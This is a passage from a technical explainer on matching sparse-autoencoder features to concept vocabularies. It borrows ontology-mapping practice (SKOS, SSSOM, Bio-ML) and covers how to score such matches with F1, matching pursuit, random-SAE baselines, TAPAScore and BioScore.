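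A residual entry can make a feature map look more complete than it is. If a list of bird attributes included "other pattern", every feature for an unlisted pattern would have a broader match. The map should mark such matches so that readers can count them separately.

SNOMED International's *Scope and Procedures* allows a concept to have no code when ICD-10 requires more detail than the concept contains, or when the concept is outside the scope of the classification. Many normal findings, for example, are marked "Not classifiable". The same distinction is useful for features. A feature for spotted breasts is within the scope of a bird vocabulary that happens to lack the term, while a feature for blurred backgrounds is outside it.

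The right code can also depend on the patient. SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) describes rules for the American version of ICD-10 that check age, gender and other recorded illnesses, and prompt the physician for any missing information. The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) still requires a trained coder to intervene. SSSOM has no field for such conditions, and its rows apply in every context.

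### What goes wrong when near matches count as equal

Many people chain mappings, going from one vocabulary to a second and then to a third. Matentzoglu and colleagues show the danger with O×O, a European Bioinformatics Institute service that follows cross-references between vocabularies. One step from "Free limb" in an anatomy ontology leads to "limb" in another. A second step adds seven terms, including "Extremities", which usually means hands and feet rather than whole limbs. Cross-references don't record how terms are related, so the software cannot detect that the link from "limb" to "Extremities" is loose.

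SKOS limits such chains to exactMatch, one of its five mapping relations. If A is an exactMatch of B and B is an exactMatch of C, then A is an exactMatch of C. W3C deliberately excluded closeMatch because small differences add up along a chain. SSSOM's *Applying Chaining Rules* also lets software chain broadMatch and narrowMatch, on the grounds that the result will nearly always be true.

Chaining matches is reasonable when the terms strictly contain one another, but riskier when the matches are approximate. Suppose a concept applies to 1,000 pictures, and a second, supposedly broader concept covers 950 of them. A feature is active on 40 pictures, 38 of which show the first concept. Both links are 95 percent correct. But all 38 pictures could be among the 50 that the second concept misses, and then the feature might never be active on the second concept. Anyone who chains approximate matches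 therefore has to measure the match between the first and last terms in the chain directly.

Mappings can also imply things about a vocabulary that its makers never stated. Sun and colleagues describe seven such patterns. In one, a mapper records term B1 in another vocabulary as a broader match for term A1, and term A2 in the first vocabulary as a broader match for B1. By SKOS's rules, A1 then belongs under A2. If the makers of the first vocabulary placed A2 under A1, the hierarchy now contains a cycle. If they listed the two terms as merely related, the mappings contradict that listing.

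In another error pattern, a mapper records two terms from one vocabulary as exact matches of the same outside term, which implies that the two terms are exact matches of each other. For example, recording both L features as exact matches of "starts with L" would imply that they are the same feature. Recording both as broadMatch avoids this error, because two different features can share a broader term.

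Some tools reduce the damage by keeping chains short or labelling them. According to SSSOM's *Inference* page, software should label chained mappings so that readers can tell them from mappings somebody checked. By default, SeMRA's *infer_chains*, a function for chaining mappings, follows paths of at most five steps and considers groups of at most 100 linked terms. A group with far more terms than vocabularies must contain several terms from the same vocabulary, which suggests that some link is wrong.

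### Repairing a map

A contradiction means that at least one mapping or one statement in the vocabularies is wrong, but logic alone doesn't show which. Sun and colleagues' software returns the mappings involved to the person who made them. The matching systems LogMap and AML instead repair a map automatically. In *Machine Learning-Friendly Biomedical Datasets for Equivalence and Subsumption Ontology Matching*, He, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out to replace tests in which an algorithm of this type had removed or set aside reference mappings that led to contradictions. They point out that human experts may still consider some of those mappings correct.

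Mondo, an ontology that combines several disease vocabularies, also uses probabilities. Its makers enter the vocabularies and a list of candidate mappings, each with a relation and a probability, into a program called k-BOOM. The program looks for the most likely combination of mappings that is logically coherent, and experts then correct the result by hand. This works only if the list distinguishes exact matches from broader and narrower ones.

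All these methods need concepts with enough structure for a wrong mapping to cause a contradiction. The OMIM ontology of genetic disorders is at most two levels deep, so a wrong mapping into it will often cause none. A flat list of bird attributes has the same weakness. The Gene Ontology has many linked terms, so there is more to check a mapping against.

### How well software finds equivalent and broader terms

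The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative tests matching systems every year. Its Bio-ML tasks, created by He and colleagues, cover finding an equivalent term and finding a broader term that contains the given one, a relation called subsumption. The correct equivalences come from Mondo and from UMLS, a collection that links more than 200 medical vocabularies.

He and colleagues derived the broader matches from these equivalences. For example, two disease vocabularies both list "Large Cell Acanthoma", a skin growth. Its parent in the second vocabulary is "Acanthoma", so they made "Acanthoma" the correct broader match for the first vocabulary's term. They then deleted "Large Cell Acanthoma" from the second vocabulary so that a system couldn't get the answer by finding the equivalent term and looking up its parent.

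Bio-ML scores systems in two ways. In the ranking test, a system must pick the correct term from among 100 wrong ones, many of which have similar names or are close by in the hierarchy. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct term. It is 1 if the correct term always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In the matching test, the system produces a complete map, which Bio-ML scores by precision and recall. If the answer key for this test is incomplete, correct mappings missing from it count as errors.

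*AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two problems, since in practice nobody knows beforehand whether a term has an equivalent. It first retrieves the five most similar terms from the target vocabulary, and a language model searches them for an equivalent. If the model finds one, it compares it with a parent and a child to check the level of detail. If it finds none, it searches for a broader term, moving up the hierarchy by at most two levels. An answer counts as correct only if both the term and the relation are right.

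| Vocabularies | Correct when an equivalent exists | Correct when only a broader term exists |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT to FMA (body parts) | 95.7% | 35.4% |
| SNOMED CT to NCIT (drugs) | 98.1% | 37.8% |
| NCIT to DOID (diseases) | 94.4% | 51.3% |
| HeLiS to FoodOn (food) | 75.3% | 17.4% |

These are the scores with GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from 2025, so stronger current models may do better. AgentMap still beat the earlier systems that Song and colleagues tested. When they told the systems that the answer was a broader term, AgentMap found the correct one for 39.8 percent of drugs, compared with 4.6 percent for the best earlier system.

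Song and colleagues wanted to test both relations on one shared target vocabulary. For half of the test, the answer key contained the parent of the equivalent term, but the equivalent was still in the vocabulary. A good system would choose the equivalent and be marked wrong, even though it was a better match than the parent. Song and colleagues therefore deleted those equivalents and attached each deleted term's children to its parent.

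Which broader match is correct thus depends on which more specific terms the vocabulary lacks, and it can change with the next edition. There may also be more than one correct match, because a term can have several parents, but Bio-ML's answer key contains only one of the most specific parents. AgentMap's test likewise accepts a single answer, so the scores probably understate how often the system finds a valid broader term. For a feature map, these results suggest checking broader matches with particular care and allowing several correct answers.

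### Using SAE features to match ontologies

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, use model features to link two human vocabularies. Their method, SAE-IDF, gives a language model each term along with its context, such as statements from its ontology. An SAE turns the activations at the term's own words into feature strengths, and the method averages these into one list per term. Let *a*ⱼ(*s*) be the average strength of feature *j* for term *s*. The method then weights each feature by its rarity:

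$$w_j(s) = a_j(s)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_j}\right).$$

*N* is the number of terms in the collection and *n*ⱼ the number on which feature *j* is active. A feature that is active on every term gets a weight of zero. The similarity of terms *s* and *t* is the cosine between their weighted lists:

$$\cos(s,t) = \sum_j \frac{w_j(s)\,w_j(t)}{\lVert \mathbf{w}(s)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{w}(t)\rVert}.$$

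Each feature contributes one term to this sum, so a user can see which features produced a match.

With an SAE of 131,072 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B, SAE-IDF reached an MRR of 0.817 on Bio-ML's disease task, compared with 0.779 for simple text comparison and 0.701 for the model's ordinary activations. This result depended on both the SAE features and the rarity weights. The SAE features without the weights scored 0.696, and a random dictionary with the weights scored 0.692. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAE-IDF only equalled the text comparison.

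The weights matter because some features are active on almost everything. One labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributors to 99 percent of the unweighted matches examined. In a test on conference vocabularies, the weights moved the correct match for the Chinese word for "fee" from 40th place to first, and a feature labelled "fees and payment structures" accounted for 88 percent of the similarity. Errors can also be traced to particular features. For example, the method confused "has first name" with "has name" because both strongly activated a feature for variable names in computer code.

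Yang and colleagues also combined four collections of mathematical statements by linking pairs that were each other's best match. Chains of these links agreed with the direct links 98 percent of the time, but Yang and colleagues warn that a single false link merges two correct groups. Every term in their tests had a counterpart, so the method doesn't yet decide when no match exists. It also doesn't distinguish an equivalent term from a broader one. They did not compare it with specialised systems such as BERTMap. The results show that features carry enough information to connect two vocabularies, but not that any one feature corresponds to a disease term, because two terms can share several features that each match both poorly.

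### A sample record for one feature

The SSSOM format can hold most of what a feature map needs. The record below is for an invented feature, number 407 in an SAE for a bird classifier. The last five rows are extension fields, which SSSOM permits.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| subject_id | bird-sae:407 |
| subject_source_version | Layer 4, dictionary of 8,192 features, first training run |
| predicate_id | skos:broadMatch |
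| object_id | bird-attributes:striped-belly |
| object_source_version | Attribute list, version 1 |
| mapping_justification | semapv:UnspecifiedMatching |
| confidence | 0.95 |
| similarity_score | 0.08 |
| similarity_measure | Shared cases divided by all cases of either |
| comment | Active on the striped bellies of one species |
| probe_dataset | 5,000 photographs, 600 with striped bellies |
| activity_cutoff | Strength above 0.5 |
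| active_cases | 50, of which 48 show striped bellies |
| precision_and_recall | 0.96 and 0.08 |
| effect_on_prediction | Not tested |

The confidence is high and the similarity is low because the mapper is nearly sure that the feature covers only a small part of the concept. A second row could state that the same pair is not an exactMatch, which would stop a later user from proposing that match again. If tests on other pictures showed that the feature also responds to striped wings, the relation would change from broadMatch to an overlap.

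None of the nine values that SSSOM's *Slot* page lists for the justification field means "compared on labelled examples". The closest values describe matching names, similar meanings or a curator's judgement, so the record uses "unspecified" and gives the evidence in the added fields.

This awkwardness reflects a deeper difference between a medical term and a feature. A disease term usually has a name and synonyms, and often a written definition. Philosophers and curators dispute whether such terms name real kinds, but they have a text to refer to. A feature has only its behaviour, and its label is a guess based on some of that behaviour, so comparing the label with the vocabulary tests the guess rather than the feature itself. Ontology matching also relies heavily on names. Yang and colleagues note that about half of the correct pairs in their biomedical tests have identical labels.

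A definition also applies to patients nobody has examined yet, whereas the record for feature 407 covers only 5,000 photographs and one cutoff. Features have no curated hierarchy either, so logical checks can use only the vocabulary's hierarchy. When editors retire a term from a medical vocabulary, they can point to a replacement, but a newly trained SAE comes with no list of which earlier features its own features replace.

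Features are easier to study than ontology terms in one respect, because a researcher who doubts a feature's label can run the model on new inputs or switch the feature off. A curator who doubts a term's definition may have to ask the people who wrote it. Ronge and colleagues could not have found out by comparing names that their coffee feature also responds to "coffin".

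## Scoring a match and testing it

The sample record for feature 407 listed a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.08. A mapper can easily get both numbers by counting photographs. It is harder to show that a match is better than chance, and that the feature responds to the concept rather than to something that usually accompanies it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped belly. Feature A is active on 60 photographs, and 50 of these show a striped belly. That makes 50 hits, 10 false alarms (A is active but there is no striped belly) and 50 misses (striped bellies on which A is inactive). With *h*, *a* and *m* for the three counts, precision and recall are

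$$P = \frac{h}{h+a}, \qquad R = \frac{h}{h+m}.$$

A has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.50. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2h}{2h+a+m}.$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. Feature A's F1 is 100/160, or 0.625. Feature B is active on 45 photographs, 40 of which show striped bellies, so its F1 is 0.552.

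F1 doesn't show whether a feature is broader or narrower than the concept, so a mapper who reports only F1 loses the distinction between broadMatch and narrowMatch. In the table, a narrower feature that detects half the striped bellies with no false alarms has the same F1 as a broader one that detects all of them with 100 false alarms.

| Feature | Active on | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
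|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.735 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.552 | 0.714 |
| Narrower | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Broader | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Always active | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.182 | 0.122 |

The last column comes from the more general F-beta score, in which a number β sets how much recall counts:

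$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,h}{(1+\beta^2)\,h + a + \beta^2 m}.$$

At β = 1 this is F1. At β = 0.5 a miss costs only a quarter as much as a false alarm, so the narrower feature wins. At β = 2 the two features swap scores. (Researchers who match features to protein annotations adjust F1 in another way, because one annotation can span many positions.)

Feature A has high precision and middling recall, which suggests a narrower match, but the mapper has to look at the 10 photographs that were false alarms to confirm this. The match is narrower if they show striped bellies that the annotators missed, and overlapping if they show striped wings.

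All these scores also depend on how common the concept is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by calling every case positive. If the concept applies to a fraction *p* of the cases, that F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.18 for a concept in 10 percent of the photographs and 0.67 for one in half of them. An F1 of 0.65 is therefore respectable for "striped belly", but a classifier with no information can beat it on an attribute that half the birds have.

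Precision changes too. If the mapper tested A on 500 striped bellies and 500 others, and A's hit and error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise from 0.83 to 0.98. Many probe datasets balance positive and negative examples like this, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to how often the feature is right on ordinary photographs.

### Checking recall without labels

Most features in a language model have no labelled dataset for measuring recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a partial substitute. They showed a language model 15 texts on which a feature was active and asked for ten new ones like them. The share of new texts that activate the feature is its *sensitivity*. The procedure uses no written label, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

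One study tested an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, using new texts meant to resemble the examples that activate each feature. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. To check the resemblance, people compared the new texts with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, against 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate a feature, fell as SAEs got wider in all seven designs tested.

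Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, because the others were too rare or stopped responding when the text was shortened. A feature can also have high sensitivity but low recall for a concept. For example, a feature for the striped bellies of one species could be active on every new photograph of that species and still miss most striped bellies.

In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of features can be active at once. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* points out that a feature drops out when enough others outrank it, even if the evidence for it hasn't changed. A feature that responds to a belly against a plain sky can therefore miss the same belly in a busy photograph.

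### Building a group with matching pursuit

Features A and B share 5 hits and no false alarms. If either one counts as a sign of a striped belly, the pair is active on 100 photographs with 85 hits, and its F1 is 0.85. Because of feature splitting, many concepts match a combination of features like this one better than they match any single feature.

Trying every possible group is out of the question with thousands of features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, build groups one feature at a time with a method they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

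1. Score every feature against the cases of the concept that the group doesn't cover yet, and pick the best.
2. Add it to the group, which counts as active whenever at least one member is.
3. If the group's F1 on all the photographs has not gone up, leave the new feature out and stop. Otherwise cross off the cases it covers and start again, up to a maximum group size.

In the example, all 100 striped bellies start uncovered. A scores 0.625 and B 0.552, so A joins the group first, leaving 50 bellies uncovered. B is active on 35 of those 50. It is also active on 10 other photographs, which lower its score even though 5 of them are striped bellies that A already covers. B's score for this round is 70/95, or 0.74. Adding B raises the group's F1 from 0.625 to 0.85, so B stays, and 15 bellies remain uncovered.

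Picking the features with the best individual scores would fail here if the SAE also had a feature E, active on 58 of A's 60 photographs, including 49 of A's hits. E has a higher F1 (0.620) than B but adds nothing to A. Klotz and colleagues saw this problem on real data. For groups of ten features from one type of SAE, picking by individual score achieved 0.08 with a small dictionary and 0.16 with a larger one, while FBMP achieved 0.34 and 0.40 (all after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE).

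A little algebra shows what it takes for a new feature to stay. Let the group have *h* hits and be active on *n* photographs, and let the concept apply to *c*. Its F1 is 2*h*/(*n* + *c*). If a feature brings in *x* more photographs, *y* of them hits, F1 rises exactly when

$$\frac{y}{x} > \frac{h}{n+c} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

Lipton and colleagues proved the corresponding rule for choosing a cutoff, which *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) also derives. To maximise F1, a case should be called positive when its probability of being positive exceeds half the best achievable F1. While A is alone in the group, adding another feature raises F1 even if more than two-thirds of the photographs it brings in are false alarms. A group can therefore reach a good F1 while including many false alarms, so its precision should be reported too. This may be part of why Klotz and colleagues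 got their best results by picking features with F0.5, which penalises false alarms more than F1 does.

FBMP can also stop too soon. Suppose feature C is active on 20 photographs, of which 8 are bellies not yet covered and 12 are new false alarms. Feature D is active on 30 striped bellies and nothing else, but A already covers 20 of them. In the third round C scores 0.457 and D scores 0.444, so the method picks C. Adding C would lower the group's F1 to 0.845, so the search ends, even though adding D would have raised it to 0.905. Someone who cares about a particular concept should try a few other features by hand after the search stops.

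A more basic limit is that FBMP joins features only with "or". (The printed formula for the average score uses the sign for "and", but the algorithm and the text use "or". With "and", A and B together would score 0.095.) Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a striped belly that an SAE splits into one feature for stripes and one for the belly. Joining these with "or" gives a combination that is active on every bird that has stripes anywhere or whose belly is in view. Matching a striped belly requires "and", which La Rosa and Gilpin's search for neuron labels allows.

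### The best of many features

A mapper who picks the best of thousands of features will find a fair match even when none of them has anything to do with the concept. If each feature is active on a random 60 of the 1,000 photographs, the average feature hits 6 striped bellies and has an F1 of 0.075. But the best of 128 such features typically has 12 hits and an F1 of 0.15. The best of 4,096 typically has 15 hits and an F1 of 0.19, and the best of 131,072 has 18 hits and an F1 of 0.225.

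Rare concepts make this worse. If a concept and each of 4,096 random features occur in just 10 photographs, the average F1 is about 0.01, but the best random feature usually reaches 0.2. A fair test therefore compares the best real feature with the best random feature, because comparing it with an average one makes almost anything look significant.

Scoring the winner again on new photographs removes most of the problem, since a lucky feature falls back to about 0.075. Another check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times, recording the best score each time. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for the feature that differs most in average strength between two groups of inputs. The real difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached the real one, so the probability of such a result by chance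 is below 0.5 percent. If the mapper builds groups with FBMP, each shuffle has to include the group-building, because a search over groups has far more chances to find a lucky match than a search over single features.

Beating shuffled labels is a weak test, though. Similar photographs produce similar activations in a trained model, so even a random direction in its activation space tends to pick out photographs that look alike. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same matching on an SAE with random weights and subtract its average F1. This untrained score rose steadily as they enlarged the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 features, on both datasets and both models they studied.

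### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used tougher baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but kept some parts at or near random values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed random and only the encoder could learn. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, and only its thresholds and the decoder could learn. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but their cosine similarity with their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or higher.

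One of the tests by Korznikov and colleagues closely resembles concept matching. They picked the single feature whose average strength differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a simple classifier on it. For one SAE design, the classifier was 70 percent accurate with a feature from either the random decoder or the fully trained SAE. It was 65 percent accurate with one from the random encoder, and guessing would give 50 percent. They conclude that, with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

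They also tested edits. Copying the right feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs both scored about 0.73, while those with a random decoder scored about 0.6, so training did matter on this test. The near-ties reported in the paper's abstract also need qualifying, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

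Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They mixed 3,200 known features into 100-dimensional activations and trained four types of SAE on them. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 percent of the variation, yet one of those three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units, and an SAE is most likely to miss rare concepts.

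Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote labels for the features and used them to pick out words that activate each feature. In the larger models, labels for the random copies did about as well as labels for the trained ones, but in small models the labels for the trained versions did better by a clearer margin.

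In the random models, most features were active on only one or a few words at every layer, while in the trained models, features in later layers covered a wider range of words. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a clean "coffee" feature in a network that has learned nothing about coffee. When a single word is enough to identify a concept, a high F1 shows very little about what the model has learned.

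| Baseline | What it keeps from the real search | What a clearly higher real score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The features and how often the concept occurs | The feature and the concept are associated |
| Untrained SAE | The trained model's activations | Training the SAE gave better units than random directions |
| Partly frozen SAE | The activations and some of the SAE's training | The freely learned parts of the SAE matter |
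| SAE on a random model | The inputs and the model's architecture | The match depends on something the model learned |

### Which scores separate trained from untrained SAEs

Klotz and colleagues tested whether existing scores for SAEs on image models pass such a check. They used two datasets, CUB, which has 312 attributes of birds, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. They ran the images through two widely used image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the resulting activations. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch of images rather than the number for each image, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 features. The researchers counted a feature as active at any strength above zero.

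They then compared the trained SAEs for CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations on three existing scores:

- The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images are that strongly activate a feature. It barely changed between trained, untrained and random features on either dataset.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to link features to attributes. It barely changed on CUB but did drop on COCO.
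- CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the model's activation space remain neighbours in the SAE's. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The average F1 of the best matches fell clearly in both random conditions, whether the matches were single features or FBMP groups. The test may be unfair to MS and FMS, which were designed for single features but which Klotz and colleagues averaged over whole SAEs. CKNNA measures how well an SAE preserves the layout of the activation space, and random directions can preserve it well without matching any concept.

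FBMP groups of up to three features matched better than single features throughout, but allowing larger groups helped little on average. Klotz and colleagues found that when they allowed up to 20 features for each CUB attribute, half the attributes were matched with five or fewer. They suspect that an SAE hasn't really learned an attribute that needs more than ten. Even the best groups on CLIP scored well below a linear classifier trained on the attribute labels, so much of the information about the attributes was in CLIP's activations but wasn't isolated by the SAE features.

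The labels also limit these scores. A group matched to "orange upperparts" was most active on four birds with orange plumage, but three of them had it on the underside, so the annotators were right not to give those three the attribute. One bird that the "striped breast" group picked out had a striped breast but was wrongly labelled as not having one. F1 counts both cases as false alarms, though only the first is a real mismatch. None of the top four images was right for "purple underparts", which very few birds have.

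### Changing one attribute at a time

One COCO feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Such a feature scores well on COCO because tennis and balls often appear together. A trained SAE will also beat any random baseline on it. To find the error, someone has to separate the ball from the tennis scene, for example by removing the ball from a tennis picture.

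Klotz and colleagues made image pairs for this purpose with Flux2, an image-editing model. For birds, they gave it a photograph to edit and a second one showing the attribute they wanted. The edit might turn a solid breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. This set, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. For each of the 2,534 pairs in the other set, synCOCO, the model removed one kind of object from a photograph. The researchers didn't try adding objects, since a car inserted into a dining room, for example, would look unlike the training images.

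People checked every pair in synCOCO, but in synCUB they checked only the pairs that a classifier had flagged. When the researchers later checked 150 unflagged synCUB pairs, they rejected 10.7 percent, so roughly one bird pair in ten may contain a faulty edit.

The score they compute from the pairs is the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. Let *I*add be the group of features matched to the attribute that the edit adds. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if feature *i* is active on the original image and 0 if not, and let *ẑ*ᵢ be the same for the edited image. The response of the group is

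$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i \;-\; \max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}} z_i.$$

The maximum is 1 if any feature in the group is active, so the response is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays as it was. The response δrem for the removed attribute has the same form. Averaging each over all pairs gives Δadd and Δrem, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

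In an invented example, a solid breast becomes spotted in each of 100 pairs. The "spotted" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δadd is 0.35. The "solid" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, so Δrem is −0.20, and the TAPAScore is 0.55. The highest possible score is 2, or 1 for synCOCO, where the edits add nothing and Δadd is set to 0. A feature that is active on every breast contributes nothing to the score, however high its recall. Neither does the tennis feature if it stays active after the ball is removed.

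For untrained SAEs and random activations, the TAPAScore was close to zero on both sets, a sharper separation than F1 gave. Klotz and colleagues also checked whether edits disturbed groups matched to unedited attributes. These groups switched on or off in 12 percent of cases on synCOCO and 21 percent on synCUB, the bird pictures. The researchers call this low, and indiscriminate switching can't inflate the TAPAScore much because switches in opposite directions cancel out. But the rate on synCUB shows that the features respond to much more than the edited attribute, though some of that may come from the edits themselves.

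Klotz and colleagues describe the TAPAScore as a test of causal alignment. It tests whether changing the picture changes the feature, but not whether changing the feature affects anything the model does afterwards. That second effect is Freiesleben's condition for saying that part of a model represents a concept. In the sample record for feature 407, "effect_on_prediction" would therefore remain "not tested" even with a good TAPAScore.

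### When a bigger dictionary matches better and responds worse

On the bird data with CLIP, the match score of TopK SAEs rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained baseline. The TAPAScore, however, peaked at a small size and then fell steeply. Features in the larger dictionaries matched the labels better in ordinary photographs but responded less when the attribute changed. A larger dictionary has more features for things that occur with an attribute, such as the species, and these can produce a high F1 as readily as features for the attribute itself. This could explain the drop, though Klotz and colleagues did not identify its cause.

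Other SAEs behaved differently on the same data. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the match score and TAPAScore rose and fell together, with the best matches at 512 and 256 features respectively. JumpReLU's TAPAScore stayed about level. On COCO, match scores grew with dictionary size for every type, but the TAPAScore eventually fell for all except Matryoshka, which peaked at 2,048 features but scored lower overall. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the declines were milder, and on the bird data Matryoshka's TAPAScores were highest for its largest dictionaries.

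Across all the CLIP configurations, better match scores went with better TAPAScores on the bird data. On COCO, the two scores were nearly unrelated for FBMP groups and negatively related for single features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, groups of up to three features picked with F0.5, and using the TAPAScore alongside the match score. Their largest dictionary had only 4,096 features and their data came from two image collections, so we can't infer from their results what size would be moderate for a language model. It is safer to conclude only that dictionary size should not be chosen by match score alone.

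### Penalising features that follow several concepts

Edited image pairs are hard to make for some concepts, such as plasma cells, which can't easily be removed from an image of tissue without changing anything else. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses the other concepts in the vocabulary instead. Its benchmark, BioScore, tests whether pathology image models have features for 52 cell identities. Each identity is a cell type, such as plasma cells or pancreatic islet cells, defined by marker genes.

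The reference comes from tissue sections in which a machine recorded the location of each gene's RNA. Vilars and colleagues cut the images of 27 sections into 112,056 small patches and computed how strongly each identity's marker genes are expressed in each patch. They trained an SAE on every image model without using any gene data, then compared the activity of its features with these gene maps. Feature activity and gene expression both vary by degree, so they use a correlation instead of F1.

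Different kinds of immune cell often sit in the same places. A feature that follows immune tissue in general will correlate with plasma cells, B cells and T cells alike and could pass as the best match for each. Some correlation with the neighbours is unavoidable, however. Let ρ(*g*, *s*) be the correlation between feature group *g* and identity *s*, and ρ(*s*, *s*′) the correlation between two identities. If *g* follows *s* and otherwise contains only noise, its correlation with *s*′ should be ρ(*s*, *s*′) ρ(*g*, *s*). The impurity *U* measures how far the actual correlations exceed that:

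$$U(g,s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{s'\in S'}\big[\rho(g,s') - \rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)\big]_+^2}\,.$$

*S*′ contains the other identities found on the same sections, and the small plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The quality of the match is then

$$Q(g,s) = \rho(g,s) - \lambda\,U(g,s), \qquad \lambda = 3.$$

In an invented example, a group correlates 0.6 with plasma cells, and the maps of plasma cells and B cells correlate 0.5. A pure plasma-cell group should correlate 0.3 with B cells, so if this group's actual correlation is 0.5, the excess is 0.2. If B cells are one of four other identities and the remaining three have no excess, *U* is 0.1 and the quality is 0.3. A second group that correlates only 0.45 with plasma cells but has no excess would score higher.

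Without the penalty, several of the 52 identities shared a best-matching feature group, so there were only 34 to 43 distinct groups, depending on the image model. With the penalty, there were 46 to 51. The ranking of the 11 image models hardly changed, so someone who only wants to know which model is better could leave the penalty out. But the penalty changes many of the matches in a map of individual features.

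The count of distinct groups is not independent evidence for the penalty, because Vilars and colleagues chose λ = 3 as the point where that count levels off. They had also merged identities whose maps were too alike before scoring. We would expect good matches to give each identity a different group, but a mapper could also do this by assigning second-best groups. If two concepts overlap, as "striped belly" and "striped breast" might, it may be correct for them to share a feature.

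BioScore also has to account for the number of candidates, since the SAEs ranged from 6,144 to 20,480 features. Vilars and colleagues clustered each SAE's features into 3,000 groups to give every model the same number of chances. The clustering made little difference, as no model's score changed by more than 0.008 without it. Using equal numbers makes the models comparable, but it doesn't show how high the best of 3,000 groups would score by luck. The eight pathology models scored between 0.30 and 0.37, and three models trained on ordinary photographs scored between 0.21 and 0.23.

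The choice of correlation affects what kind of match scores highest, much as β does in F-beta. Vilars and colleagues use Pearson's correlation, which gives more weight to the spots where an identity is strongest. When they tried a rank correlation, the highest-scoring groups were broader, active on a median of 5.1 percent of the patches instead of 1.7 percent.

They also fit linear regressions to predict the gene map of each of 27 identities from an image model's activations. The predictions ranked the image models in a similar order to the feature groups but correlated much more strongly with the identities' maps, averaging 0.33 to 0.54 compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the feature groups. As with the bird attributes, a low match score does not prove that the model lacks the concept.

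A low score can also result from chance in training the SAE. Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs per image model, differing only in their random starting values. Each model's overall score varied by about 0.01 or less, but results for single identities varied more. The quality of the best match for pancreatic islet cells in the model CHIEF ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, apparently because only some of the five SAEs developed a feature for them.

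## Measuring what no concept matches

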